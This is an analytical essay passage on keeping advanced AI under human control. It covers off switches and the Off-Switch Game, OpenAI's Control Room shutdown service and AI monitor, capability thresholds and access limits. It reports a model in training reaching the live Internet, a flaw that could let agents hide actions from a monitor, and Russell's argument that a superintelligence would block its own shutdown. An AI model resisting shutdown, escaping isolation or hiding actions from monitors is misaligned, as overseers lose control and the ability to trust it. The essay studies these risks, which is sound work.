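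The evidence for the argument about intelligence is mixed. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything. Since 2024, however, developers have relied more on training in which a model tries different approaches, often using tools, and receives rewards for good results. As a compromise, OpenAI lets models practise searching on a stored copy of the web, so they gain experience of acting without access to the live Internet.

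Some people have worried that answer-only systems would make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an agent could use plans from a language model that was already very good at planning. It considers the unusual conclusion that researchers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on answer-only planners, so that influential agents appear before such good plans are available. In practice, developers built agents out of the language models themselves, so a large gap between planning and acting had little time to develop.

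### Switching a machine off

Owners who connect an AI to many things may still expect to disconnect it if it misbehaves. In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), calls the off switch perhaps AI researchers' most common answer to worries about superintelligence.

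Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the switch and taken steps to prevent its use. It would have reason to do this even if it didn't fear death, because it can't achieve its objective, whatever that is, once someone has turned it off. He says we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

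The comparison with Go assumes that the machine has a way to respond. In Go, both players place stones on the same board, so the better player usually wins. A machine in a locked room, whose electricity someone else controls, may have no useful action available even if it understands its situation perfectly. Russell's argument gives a good reason why a machine might resist, but whether it could depends on what it can reach and whom it can persuade.

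Russell's own remedy is to take away the motive by building machines that are unsure what people want. He and his colleagues analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). A machine is considering an action that would be worth u to a person, but it does not know u. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when u is positive, then

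E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 60 per cent and −10 with a probability of 40 per cent. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the machine does better by leaving the person in charge of the switch.

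The machine gains nothing by waiting if it becomes certain of u, and it gains less if the person makes mistakes. With an error rate of ε, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 10ε, which is less than acting at once if the person is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The result also assumes that the machine already aims at what is good for the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee for a language model.

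In 2026 OpenAI built a shutdown switch that works regardless of the model's motives. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it requests permission from a central service called Control Room. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room denies the request, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, requests to the models fail until it recovers. OpenAI has applied this rule to its most advanced research models first.

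Deciding to use the switch may take much longer than 35 seconds. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags something. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitor, which is another AI model, can now also stop a task through Control Room. This removes most of the delay, but stopping a task this way depends on the monitor's judgement. The switch also works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

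People may hesitate to use a working switch if they have come to depend on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki include human dependence among the reasons why an off switch may not be enough. Suppose there is a probability p that an AI is about to cause a loss L, and that stopping it would cost C. Stopping is worthwhile on average only if

pL > C

If L, the loss from ignoring a correct warning, is $10 billion and stopping the system costs $10 million, operators should stop it even if the warning has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. If hospitals, banks and airlines come to rely on the system, and stopping it would cost $2 billion, the warning needs a 20 per cent chance of being right. Operators would then wait for more evidence, which gives a real problem longer to develop.

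Suddenly losing a system that people depend on can be very disruptive. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Dependence doesn't make control impossible, though. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate work may still keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. A hospital that regularly practises working without its AI, for example, is disrupted less by a shutdown and so can switch the AI off more easily.

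### Limits on capability

Rules for AI differ in what brings them into effect and in what they then require.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold in the EU's AI Act | Training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold | A model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own | Stricter safeguards |
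| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | After a network restriction failed | No tool use for the most capable models until OpenAI had fixed and tested the restriction |
| US–Chinese statement of 2024 | At all times | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The EU threshold is based on a rough measure of capability, but developers are allowed to exceed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. Under the Act, the European Commission presumes that these models pose a "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties.

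Computing power is also an imperfect measure of capability. For most language models, the number of operations in training is about

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If so, after three years developers could match a model at the threshold with about a twenty-third of the computing power. The Commission can change the threshold to take account of this.

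OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold based on what a model can do in tests. Under the 2025 version, the company had to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

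The threshold therefore led to burdensome precautions but did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra in early September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. It had a reason to, since much of the framework dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical. But a limit is not a firm commitment if the company can rewrite it as a model reaches it.

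OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a ceiling that all developers would share. In Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he suggests that laboratories agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Its logarithm is

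L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when L falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be and doesn't propose this range as the ceiling. Exame points out two difficulties with such a rule. Laboratories use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity its developer measured earlier. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

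In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and human capabilities grew. If people become more capable by using AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the limits would rise with the technology they were supposed to restrain. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. But until the proposal has a number and someone to enforce it, no one could tell whether a company had broken it.

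Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is a real but temporary limit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects will continue during the delay and partly make up for it. No group of developers has yet kept to a shared limit on AI intelligence, so there is no evidence of how well developers would keep to one.

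### Limits on access

When OpenAI released Astra, it made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group of approved testers access to the full cyber functions. The public version still has the ability, so the restriction works only as long as the safeguards recognise dangerous requests. The restriction also limits defenders. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues against confining advanced cyber capabilities to a few organisations, partly because criminals can already do real harm with less advanced models.

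There is little public evidence of how well this restriction has worked. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models, and a limit on customers does not cover that work. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate risk.

OpenAI imposed a broader limit on access after a model in training reached the Internet on 20 September. It stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

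OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and resumed training and internal use of the models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It kept one part of the restriction: its frontier models now train without access to the live Internet. OpenAI also concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that isolation alone can't constrain highly capable models, and it now combines several layers of isolation with monitoring.

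Outsiders can't yet confirm that the new restrictions hold. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

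These failures show that access limits are less reliable than their designers assumed. They don't show how often such limits fail, because a restriction that works produces no incident to report. The failures also have more than one cause. A capable model may have searched for a gap in its restrictions, which supports the argument for limiting intelligence. But engineers had left that gap, and they could close it without making the model less intelligent.

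The narrowest access limit concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This limit doesn't depend on how intelligent an AI is or how that is measured. But the statement is not a treaty, it provides for no inspections, and Russia was not part of it. No one has publicly shown that either country has broken it, but both keep the details of their command systems secret. A human decision could also rest on a machine's mistaken warning, as the Patriot crew's did in 2003.

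### Rules that count both

Sharkey and colleagues use "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities an AI system has to influence the world. New affordances can create risks that earlier tests did not cover, so an auditor who approved a model for use in a chat window would need to examine it again before its owner gave it a bank account.

The EU's AI Act partly reflects this idea. The Commission can decide that a model poses a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and Annex XIII lists the criteria. Some concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its results on tests. Others include its level of autonomy, the tools it has access to and how many people use it. The Commission presumes that a model has a large reach if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the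 EU.

Amodei's proposals for US law would also cover more than a model's abilities. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. A test of capability would then determine who could have access. But a release ban would not by itself stop the company from using the model internally, so the assessment before internal use would have to cover what the model could reach there.

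These rules apply mainly to developers, but customers often add the tools. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Connecting a model to a bank account or a factory takes no training, so it doesn't reach that threshold. The Act has separate duties for certain high-risk uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, so whether anyone has to reassess the model depends on what the customer connects it to.
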